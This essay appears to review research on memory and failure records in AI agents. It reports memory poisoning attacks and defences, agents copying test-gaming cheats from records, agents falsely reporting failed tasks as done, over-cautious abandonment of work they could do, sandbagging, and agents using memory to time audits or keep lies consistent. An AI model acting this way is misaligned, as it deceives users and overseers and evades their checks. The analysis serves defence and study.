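Chen and colleagues' results give some support to this. They put complete logs of earlier tasks, including failed attempts and the revisions that followed, directly into the agent's input. When the logs came from related tasks, 0.7% of outcomes got worse on tasks the agent usually solved, compared with an average of 2.5% for the five memory systems. When unrelated tasks were mixed in, the figures were 4.2% for the logs and 3.7% for the memory systems. The agent also took about a third fewer steps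 than it did without memory. Raw logs were not clearly more harmful than condensed notes, although many of the logs came from tasks the agent had eventually completed.

Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of failures by building memories from successful attempts only, failed attempts only, or both. In a crafting game and in ScienceWorld, lessons from failures alone led to better scores than lessons from successes alone, and combining them led to the best scores. But when agents received only the written lessons, those from failures alone also made them fail the most tasks they could already do, 9.3% in the crafting game and 9.4% in ScienceWorld.

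None of these experiments compares an agent that sees the full log of a failed attempt, clearly marked as a failure, with the same agent without the log. Until someone runs that test, a written lesson that describes the mistake and an alternative is probably safer to give an agent than the full log.

### Lessons that agents can check

A system that writes lessons can still attribute a failure to the wrong action. An attempt may contain dozens of actions but has only one outcome, so the system has to guess which action was responsible. In the crafting game, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a valid procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent that saw only the lessons followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

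Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a short explanation of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full log. The agent has instructions to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. In the crafting game, the agent opened the log of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. Claude's false landmark note in *Pokémon Red* was a similar error, which Claude also corrected from the original logs.

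| Agent's memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to logs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The lessons alone account for most of the improvement. The links add to it but raise the cost per task by about 17%. When the memory came only from failed attempts, the links cut the share of spoiled tasks from 9.3% to 7.1% in the crafting game, and from 9.4% to 8.9% in ScienceWorld.

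Part of the benefit may come from telling the agent to doubt its lessons. In the three text-based games, agents with WikiTrace outscored agents with lessons alone even in runs where they opened no logs, and in those runs they reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Lee and colleagues did not test the instruction without the links, though that version would be easier for a developer to try.

### Failures recorded as successes

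An agent can't use a log to correct a lesson if the log records the wrong outcome. In the calendar and task-list experiments with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed 348 runs and told the user that the task was done in 347 of them. If a memory system labeled runs based on those messages, an agent that succeeded at 46% of its tasks would have almost no recorded failures to consult.

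The false successes could also make the next failure more likely. They would look like further evidence that the old field name works, and agents with more apparent successes checked less. Xu and colleagues did not test this, because every earlier task in their experiments was a real success.

A separate language model can judge the outcomes, but its mistakes do more harm in some systems than in others. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, tolerated many wrong labels. But Xiong and colleagues' agents copied stored outputs directly, and the driving agent did worse with examples the model had approved than with no added examples.

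Removing bad entries also depends on accurate labels. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that had led to poor results on average. When they judged results against the correct answers, the deletions raised accuracy on health-record queries from 38.9% to 42.7% and on detecting network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the system had deleted good examples.

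Checking the actual result of a task is more reliable than asking the agent how it went. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when agents used an outdated call and then read back what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. A memory system could use the same kind of check to label its records.

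## Can a record of failures make an agent too cautious?

Even a correctly labelled record can mislead an agent that uses it to decide what to attempt. Suppose an agent fails at a kind of task twice through bad luck and then stops accepting such tasks. It will never make the later attempts that would show those failures were unusual. If its first two attempts had been lucky successes, it would have carried on, and some later failures would have corrected its optimism.

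Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never did so again. As Fujikawa points out in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, the cat would not jump on a cold stove either. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Long tasks are risky in this sense because an agent may well fail at a long task it can usually do.

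### Two failures at the start

Suppose an agent handles 100 types of task and would succeed at each 60% of the time. It drops a type if its first two attempts both fail, and otherwise makes 20 attempts. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it drops 16% of the types.

| First two attempts | Types | Recorded success rate after two attempts | Average recorded rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
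| Two successes | 36 | 100% | 64% |
| One success, one failure | 48 | 50% | 59% |
| Two failures | 16 | 0% | 0% |

The recorded rates for types with lucky starts have fallen almost to the true rate, but those for types with unlucky starts haven't changed. The 100 recorded rates therefore average 51%, although the true rate is 60% for every type. The agent's overall total is still about 1,027 successes in 1,712 attempts, or 60%, because each dropped type contributes only two attempts, so the total doesn't reveal the problem.

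The rule is much harsher if the agent applies it for as long as it operates. At a 60% success rate, the agent will fail twice in a row after about nine attempts on average, so it would eventually drop every type of task it can do.

### Why more retrieval doesn't help and retrials do

If an agent has failed both times it tried a type of task, even perfect retrieval will find only those two failures. In Denrell and March's analysis, less reliable recall weakens the bias towards caution, since a learner that forgets a bad start may try again. Shrinking the agent's estimated success rate for that type of task towards its general success rate helps somewhat, but only another attempt can show whether that type of task is an exception.

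*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) includes a proof about a learner that always picks the option with the best average so far. If one option fails in all its opening trials and another succeeds at least once, the learner never returns to the option that failed. More opening trials make this less likely but can't rule it out. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests requiring a lesson such as "API X is unreliable" to cite three concrete failures. In the example, waiting for a third failure would cut the share of wrongly dropped types from 16% to 6.4%.

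If the agent retries each dropped type once and resumes those that succeed, about 6.4 of the 16 types remain dropped. About 2.6 remain after a second round of retries, and about one remains after a third.

An agent that only rarely retries the types it has dropped keeps some of its bias. Denrell (2024) shows this in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* with a learner whose payoffs average zero. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An opening average of +1 shrinks on average to about 0.17, because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while an opening average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final average is negative 59% of the time. Allowing for sample size doesn't fully solve this. Learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average,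 but most still end up underestimating the option.

People don't always show the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not become risk-averse when payoffs changed over time. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two identical options and arranged the early results to favour one. They saw signs of a lasting bias when the reward was avoiding something unpleasant.

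A developer can build retrials into an agent's choices by giving a bonus to whatever it has seldom tried. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, do this for an agent that chooses among four ways of using its past attempts, one of which is to draw warnings from failures. The score for each is

average reward + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of similar past attempts, n is how many of them used that method, and c sets the size of the bonus. With 20 similar attempts, a method tried twice gets a bonus of 1.22c and one tried ten times gets 0.55c. The same formula could score types of task.

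The agent also discards each lesson after using it and keeps only the raw attempts and their outcomes, so a mistaken ban can't pass directly to the next task. The agent completed more new tasks than three other memory designs in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison tested the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

An agent can retry a failed approach without using real work. In *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent can schedule practice projects to test a lesson that may be uncertain or too general.

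### What the record leaves out

An agent learns outcomes only for the tasks it attempts. Suppose it received 100 requests, declined 40 and succeeded at 45 of the other 60, for a recorded success rate of 75%. Had it attempted all 100, its success rate could have been anywhere from 45%, if it failed at all 40 it declined, to 85%, if it succeeded at all of them. The record alone can't narrow that range. As with the cautious model in the contract example, the recorded rate is probably too high for a typical request, but it doesn't show whether the refusals were sensible.

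The agent can narrow the range by saving its refusals and attempting a random sample of them. If it tries ten of the 40 and succeeds at four, it can estimate that it would have succeeded at about 16 of the 40, for an overall success rate of (45 + 16) / 100, or 61%. The sample has to be random, since choosing the ten most promising refusals would repeat the original problem. A memory system should also label refusals separately, because counting them as failures would make the agent's caution seem justified by tasks it never tried.

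A record that holds only failures gives no base rate, and it can also rank options in the wrong order. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a group of search agents that share a failure memory. Each entry lists the type of failure, advice, how often the failure has recurred and when it last happened. The more often it recurs, the stronger the advice not to retry. That makes sense for a search that keeps finding nothing. But for long tasks, a method that failed ten times in 100 attempts would get a stronger warning than one that failed four times in five.

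A record of failures alone also makes it hard to tell which action was to blame. In a case from *PEARL* (2026), a training method for agents, the agent inspected the specification of a contacts tool before using it. This sensible step appeared in both failed and successful attempts, so the system did not penalise it. With only the failures, the system might have taught the agent to skip the check. Conversely, *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents may underestimate a danger when their memories contain only risks that turned out well, such as profitable high-leverage investments.

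### Records left by an older model

Developers often replace an agent's model and keep its memory. If the new model is better, the old outcomes understate what it can do, and the difference can grow quickly. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, for example, rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. Suppose a record holds 23 successes in 100 attempts by the old model and nine in 20 by the new one. Pooling them gives a success rate of about 27%, although the new model's own rate is 45%.

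| How the agent counts the attempts | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts equally | 27% |
| Old model's attempts at one-tenth weight | 38% |
| New model's attempts only | 45% |

If a task is worth starting only when the chance of success exceeds one third, the agent refuses under the first method but starts if it uses only the new model's attempts or gives the old model's attempts one-tenth weight. Refusing also prevents the new model from adding the successes that would correct the estimate. Using only the new attempts removes the old model's influence, but with 20 attempts the 95% interval for the success rate is about 26% to 66%. The one-tenth weight is a compromise, and a developer would have to set the weight by testing how well old results predict new ones.

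These choices are possible only if each entry includes the name of the model that made the attempt. Each entry should also include the agent program and tools, since a change in either can affect the result.

Discounting by age is simpler, and it can make an agent retry tasks automatically. Suppose an agent has failed twice at a type of task, and it adds two hypothetical cases at its general success rate of 60%. Its estimated chance of success is (2 × 0.6 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 30%, just below the threshold of one third. If each failure loses a tenth of its weight every month, the estimate passes the threshold in the third month and the agent tries again. But age is only a rough guide to relevance. A full disk remains a problem for as long as the company keeps the disk, while a model upgrade can make last week's failures obsolete. Wang and colleagues discount old results only when choosing how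 to use the memory, and leave old attempts available as examples.

After an upgrade, the most informative test is to retry the types of task the old model had stopped attempting. If the new model succeeds at one of these types 46% of the time, five attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Five failures would therefore be good evidence that little has changed.

When an agent's model is upgraded, the old failure rate stops being useful if the new model fails less often, but the recorded lessons may still help. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) built a set of procedures with a mid-sized model and gave them unchanged to other models. On retail customer-service tasks, the original model scored 81.4 with the procedures and the strongest new model scored 87.9, though three other models showed no measurable gain.

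Notes from a weaker model can still lower a better one's accuracy. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models, Llama and Qwen, on answering questions from each other's notes. Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points when it used Llama's notes instead of its own, while Llama's rose by 9.9 points with Qwen's. Llama's notes had left out more of the necessary facts. Rewriting the notes never restored at least 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes. When Qwen rebuilt the notes from the original history, that threshold was met in 34 of 48 cases. These results support keeping the original logs, but the tests measured factual recall, so they don't show how well warnings about failure transfer.

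### Does this happen to AI agents?

There is little direct evidence, because no published experiment appears to have followed memory-augmented agents over many tasks and measured how often they avoid work they could have done. Greater caution alone doesn't show that an agent is too cautious, since some models in the paid-contract experiment earned more by accepting fewer contracts.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on games with unfamiliar rules, provides the clearest case. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. One agent ran on Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between attempts. After one combination failed, the agent added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. This is a small example of the hot stove effect, from a single run. EvoTest still had the best average score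 of the six memory methods tested with that model, so the occasional bad rule did not outweigh its benefits.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic harm. Removing the lessons about failures from ACE, a system that keeps a growing list of advice in the agent's input, raised the average reward in a simulated online shop from 0.335 to 0.391 and the share of steps completed on recorded website tasks from 56% to 64%. In one shopping task, an agent with the lessons found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

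That agent looks overcautious, but irrelevant advice may have distracted it, and the model was small (Qwen3.5-9B). The lessons helped most when a separate monitor showed the agent a few of them only after detecting a matching failure, which raised its reward from 0.251 without any lessons to 0.364. The reward was only 0.296 when the whole list was added to the agent's permanent input. It may therefore be better to give advice on recovering from a failure during the task, and warnings that could change the plan at the start.

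Other reports describe similar behaviour without measuring how common it is. *MemGuard* (2026) examined 200 failure memories that already looked risky and found that 56 were overly broad warnings. *Agon* (2026) reports that its automated research system abandoned ideas after one negative experiment, although an early failure often means a bug in the code. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs permanently abandoned the best option more often than before training, although they earned more overall.

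Agents also make the opposite mistake of repeating what failed. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), 79% of retries at visual puzzles ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt, and seeing the full history didn't help. In their summaries, the agents blamed problems such as a click that had not registered, when they had actually run out of free spaces. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, even when told not to. A developer who weakens every warning to prevent overcaution could make agents repeat more of their failures.

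Research on refusing harmful requests is partly relevant here, because stored safety lessons could make an agent refuse harmless requests too. *RedDebate* (2025) found that they mostly did not cause this, except with one type of memory on some models. In *Membrane* (2026), a memory that contrasts harmful cases with similar harmless ones cut false refusals by more than 40%, while the share of harmful requests blocked stayed at about 90%. Pairing each failure with a similar success might likewise help a planning agent recognize when a warning doesn't apply.

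### When extra caution is worth the price

Retrying dropped tasks can produce many failures, because most of them may be tasks the agent should keep avoiding. Suppose an agent starts with 100 task types at which it succeeds 60% of the time and another 100 at which it succeeds 10% of the time. If it drops every type that fails its first two attempts, it drops 16 of the first group and 81 of the second. Retrying all 97 once produces about 79 failures and recovers about ten of the 16 types from the first group, or about eight failures for each of those types recovered. For a script that formats reports, eight failures do little harm, and the agent can then use the recovered ability hundreds of times. For a live customer database, eight failures could be ruinous, and a company that migrates once a year would have few chances to benefit.

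*On the decision to explore new alternatives* makes the same point about people. In some parts of the world, walkers who explore new paths risk stepping on a landmine. Societies often use rules or laws to stop people from exploring where a mistake could be fatal.

A falsely low estimate may also do no harm when the stakes are high. If a failure loses three times what a success gains, the agent should commit only when the success rate is above 75%. It should therefore refuse a type with a true rate of 60%, and it would make the same decision if its record showed 0%. The error matters only if the true rate is above 75%.

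An agent can often reserve its caution for the step that is hard to undo. In the migration, it could freely retry a conversion method that had failed before, as long as it used a copy of the data, but require much stronger evidence before switching the website to the new database.

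## Can memory spread unsafe habits or carry planted records?

An agent can do harm without failing its task, for example by cheating on a test or by carrying out a request it should have refused. Memory can make both more likely, even when every entry describes a real event. Outsiders can also plant false entries in the record.

### A rejected cheat is still an example

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

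When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test something closer to an agent's own record, Vaid also presented the accepted cheat as the agent's earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 copied it, while all 84 copied it when it came from a teammate.

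A failure record would include cheats that someone had caught, and agents copied caught cheats too. The rates below come from several experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the record showed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized a teammate | 68% |
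| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Nothing | 6% |

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a past cheat as permission to cheat, which fits the large effect of the label. But a rejected cheat gives no permission, so agents were probably also copying a method. No honest solution to these problems could pass every test, and the record showed code that passed them all.

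A failure record could have the same effect. The entry "Attempt 3 hard-coded the expected answer, and the reviewer rejected it" warns the next agent against the shortcut but also shows that the shortcut passes the test. In a database migration, an earlier agent might have made the row counts match by deleting problem rows from both databases. An agent that reads about this learns an easy way to pass the row-count check without migrating all the data.

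Leaving cheats out of the record may not be enough. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only the work of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying of an accepted cheat from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A safer entry might describe the fault and the honest response, such as "Test 4 expects a wrong answer. Report it and stop", and leave the cheating code in a log that reviewers can open but the agent can't. Withholding the code would be an exception to the case for linking lessons to complete logs. Nobody has tested this kind of entry, and Vaid lists removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research.

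Short notes seem to pass on less of the habit than a full history. Some agents solved a first problem where they could see a cheat that had been accepted, then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. The 95% interval for this 7-point difference runs from about −3 to +17 percentage points, so the notes may still have had some effect.

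Correcting a wrong label later is harder than labeling correctly at the start. After an honest agent warned the team chat about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, and 82% did when the check had already accepted it. A memory system that counts any code passing the visible tests as a success would store cheats as accepted work, so Vaid recommends accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests.

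Each of these tasks was a programming problem with one faulty test, and models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Harmless experience, harmful requests

An agent's record can make it less safe even if the record contains no misconduct. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless website and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful attempts, the share of harmful requests that agents carried out rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A six-point rise for one model could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to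 explain rises in all 21 comparisons. Lee and colleagues cite the result among the known harms of reusing experience.

Longer input can also make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On the browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 38% of harmful requests with these instructions and 51% with memories from ReasoningBank. The difference therefore came from the content of the memories.

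Most of that content described how to complete tasks. ReasoningBank stores lessons from failures as well as successes, but safety declined with it too. This is unsurprising because failing a harmless task usually means not finishing it, so the lesson is about how to finish. Safety declined further when more entries were retrieved.

Memory caused some of the harm by correcting mistakes that had helped keep agents safe. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output.

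*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger decline in a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary software problems, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and fulfilled 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

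An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the measure of success in its records. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which users rated the agent. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it started giving refunds too freely. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in which past ratings favoured a bad response. In one, a medical agent whose earlier patients had liked reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average across seven models, agents with memory acted against the interests of the user or the business in 72% of cases, while agents without memory never did. The instruction to treat memories as references lowered the rate to 51%. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these figures don't show how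 often real records mislead agents. But if a record used ratings to measure outcomes, a justified refusal that annoyed a customer would count as a failure.

Recording refusals as good decisions can also make agents less helpful with harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to some agents' memories. When that experience included refusals, the agents carried out far fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones. Pairing each refusal with a similar harmless request, as *Membrane* does, may ease this trade-off.

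### Planted records

Text from web pages, files and messages written by other people can end up in an agent's memory. Outsiders can use this to plant a false experience, an attack known as memory poisoning. The agent may later retrieve the entry and treat it like any other. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the planting looks like an ordinary save and the later harm looks like an ordinary retrieval. A reviewer who checks one session at a time will therefore see nothing wrong.

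*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a false memory entry can cause harm. An agent stores an unverified note that equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace, then turns it into a general lesson. When a user later asks the agent to delete only temporary files, it deletes project files too.

False entries could also distort a feasibility judgment, especially when the record is short. Three invented successes would raise the base rate for the company's migrations from 6 in 10 to 9 in 13, or 69%. An agent that starts only when its chance of success exceeds two thirds could then change its decision. In a record of a thousand attempts, three false entries would make almost no difference.

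Measured success rates for such attacks are high. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, and planted memories had a more than negligible influence on the answers of all ten. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than entries from users, which is a concern for failure records because they consist largely of tool output.

Defences help, but to very different degrees:

- In *MemPoison*, a filter for unusual entries left attacks succeeding 43% of the time. A method that sanitizes entries left 27% overall, ranging from 8% at the lowest level of difficulty to 37% at the highest.
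- *MIND* (2026) reduced two measures of attack success on reasoning questions from 47% to 20% and from 73% to 34%. On a test of general knowledge, its defence cut the rate from 50% to 4%.
- A-MemGuard, which requires several sources to agree before the system saves an entry, stopped more than 95% of attacks and slowed the system by about 15%, according to the survey of security threats.

These results come from different attacks, so they don't show which defence is best. Requiring agreement works better for common events than rare ones, since a company may have only one record of a particular migration failure. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that four defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input, including versions adapted to memory, caught only some poisoning attempts. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that defences based on instructions to the model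 can become much weaker once attackers adapt to them.

Another approach is to limit how much a stored entry can do. *Membrane*, a memory that helps a guard model decide which requests to block, presents its entries as context that the guard doesn't have to follow. Even attackers who could write directly to the store raised the share of harmful requests that got through only from 2.1% to 2.5% at most. Attackers without that access had more success making the guard too cautious. They raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% by planting entries that marked harmless requests as harmful. Fake failure records might likewise lead a planning agent to turn down work it could do.

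ExpGuard checks each lesson when the agent retrieves it, using the lesson's source and the current task. It rewrites a lesson that looks risky and checks the new version before the agent sees it. To train the system, the researchers run a task twice from the same starting point, once with the original lesson and once with a version without its advice. If the agent does harm only with the original, the lesson probably caused it. Developers could use the same comparison to find ordinary bad lessons, but it requires a copy of the environment and several repeats to rule out chance.

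### Who may write, edit and delete entries?

Human reviewers can use a readable record to find and remove a bad habit. Shao and colleagues could trace the sudden rise in refunds to one incident because they had the logs, and a developer could have deleted that entry. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, adds that people often can't watch everything an agent does and need an accurate account of what it did before they can explain why it did it.

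The account will be less accurate if the agent writes it. In nearly every run they failed, agents with outdated experience told users that the task was done, and Barkan and colleagues found that agents stay overconfident even after submitting their work. These may be honest mistakes, but DeChant describes a worse problem, an incentive to falsify memory. If developers reward an agent according to results that it reports from memory, it could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work.

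DeChant therefore proposes that people should be able to read, add and delete memories, and detach them from the rest of the system, but that agents should not be able to edit them. Applied strictly, a ban on agent edits would also block useful corrections, such as Claude's rewriting of its false landmark note in *Pokémon Red*. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for single tasks by letting their agents check a lesson against a read-only log and disregard it without changing anything.

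Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, argue that the memory system should enforce such rules itself, because an agent trying to finish a task will use whatever information helps and can be manipulated by the content it reads. Several agents may also share one memory, which would be only as safe as the least careful of them if enforcement were left to the agents. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that the system decide whether to add, merge, quarantine or reject each new entry, and keep memories private unless somebody chooses to share them.

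Separate rules for each part of a record could meet most of these concerns:

| Part of the record | Who writes it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions and results | The software that runs the agent | Nobody, though authorized people may delete it |
| Outcome | A check of the actual result, or a person | A person, after an audit |
| Lesson | The agent, subject to a check before storage | The agent may propose a new version, and the system keeps the old one |

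Each entry would also need to show where it came from and how much authority it has. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that designers mostly decide what to save by its content and neglect its source and authority. Merging entries can make the problem worse, because a planted note may become part of a general lesson that looks trustworthy. Goel and colleagues list this as a danger that their tests don't yet cover.

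Checking outcomes independently can also improve performance. *MemGuard* stores a verifier's judgment with each entry and uses it to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. It outperformed ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena's website tasks. Using the verifier only to filter new entries helped less.

People need to be able to delete entries, for example to protect customers' privacy, but deletions can bias the record. If a manager removes two embarrassing failures from the ten migrations, the success rate rises from 60% to 75%. The system could avoid this by deleting the details and keeping the outcome. It should also remove any lessons drawn from a deleted log, which requires a record of which lessons came from which logs. A capable memory system may still handle such requests badly, since Goel and colleagues found that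 strong performance can accompany poor results on user control, privacy and security.

### Does knowing its limits make an agent more dangerous?

An agent that can predict its own failures is more useful to everyone who directs it, including criminals. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed action can alert the defenders. An agent that predicts which actions will fail can avoid them and stay hidden for longer.

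Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but thinks it can answer 80, including those 60, and wants to score 40. It tries to answer 40 of the 80 and gets the rest wrong on purpose. Only about three quarters of its attempts succeed, so it scores about 30. Barkan and colleagues tested models dating up to late 2025 and think evaluators could probably detect errors of this size in them. A model with an accurate record of what it can do would come much closer to 40.

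An agent can cause this kind of harm without getting better at ranking tasks. In the paid-contract experiment, some models earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and the same general caution could reduce the number of failed attacks that defenders notice. Memory could also help an agent pursue aims of its own. DeChant warns that such an agent might learn when safety audits usually happen, or keep track of what it has told people so that its lies stay consistent. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is only a crude form of memory, so this is weak evidence about records of earlier tasks.

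Withholding records from agents would do little to stop a determined criminal, who can keep a tally of the agent's results and paste it into the instructions. It could do more against an agent that pursues its own aims. DeChant points out that an agent can look up public facts on the internet, but its own history exists only where developers store it. Developers can therefore choose which records to give it. A migration agent benefits from knowing how often large tables lock, but it doesn't need a record of which of its past actions the company's monitoring missed.

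## When is consulting the record worth its cost, and who should read it?

Even an accurate record that is safe to show to an agent takes time and money to read. It repays that cost only if it changes what the agent does, and the simplest thing it can change is whether the agent starts. Suppose that completing a task gains V, failing at it loses L, and declining it gains and loses nothing. If the probability of success is p, starting is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when

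p > L / (V + L).

With V = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.85 should start. If it then reads its record and lowers the estimate to 0.65, starting is worth 6.5 − 10.5 = −4, so it should decline. If the record lowers the estimate only to 0.80, starting is still worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the decision stays the same.

### The value of a look

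An agent doesn't know what its record will show until it reads it, so it has to judge the value of reading from the possible results. Suppose a record of this kind raises the estimate from 0.85 to 0.95 two times in three and lowers it to 0.65 one time in three. Starting without reading is worth 4. An agent that reads will start at 0.95, which is worth 8, and decline at 0.65, which is worth 0. It averages 5.33, which is 1.33 more than starting without reading, before subtracting the cost of reading. If the record could move the estimate only to 0.80 or 0.90, the agent would start either way, so reading would be worth nothing for this decision.

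Reading the record can be worth much more when it shows the cause of past failures. Suppose the low estimate comes from a disk that has filled up before, and that spending 1 to free up space raises the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.90. The agent can then gain 6 − 1 = 5 by starting in a case where it would otherwise have declined, and reading is worth 3.

The direct cost of reading a record is usually small. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) calculate the task value at which a memory breaks even by dividing its extra cost by the increase in the success rate. On their easiest customer-service tasks, a store of facts raised the cost of a session from $0.00046 to $0.00066 and the success rate from 0% to 100%, so it broke even at a fiftieth of a cent. Those tasks favoured memory, because an agent could do them only if it knew something from an earlier session. But if the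 same store raised success by only three percentage points, it would still pay for itself on any task worth more than about two thirds of a cent. Long coding tasks cost far more, and so do long records. Giving the agent full transcripts of earlier sessions was not the best value in any of the three kinds of work they tested.

### Good's theorem, and how agents break its assumptions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

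The proof compares two sums. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the different things a record might show, and let U(a | E) be the expected utility of action a for an agent that has learned E. An agent that reads first can choose the best action for each case, so it expects

Σ P(E) × max U(a | E).

An agent that doesn't read has to choose one action for all cases, so it expects

max Σ P(E) × U(a | E).

The first amount can't be smaller than the second, because an agent that reads the record can still take the same action whatever it finds. In the example, the amounts are 5.33 and 4. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each state, and so can't do worse than if it had to set one regime for the whole country.

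Good's result also covers records, since he treated consulting a record of what one already knows as another observation, worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". AI agents can fail to meet this condition and most of the others.

The guarantee requires the information to be true, but an agent's record may contain outdated lessons, wrong labels and planted entries. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail in games, and it is a game when an attacker plants an entry because the agent will read it.

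Ahmed and Salow stress that looking must not affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. Checking the forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather. But a record usually stays in a language model's input while the model works, so it can change how well the model works. Even an accurate record can do harm, because the agent may copy a cheat it has read about or apply an old fix in the wrong place.

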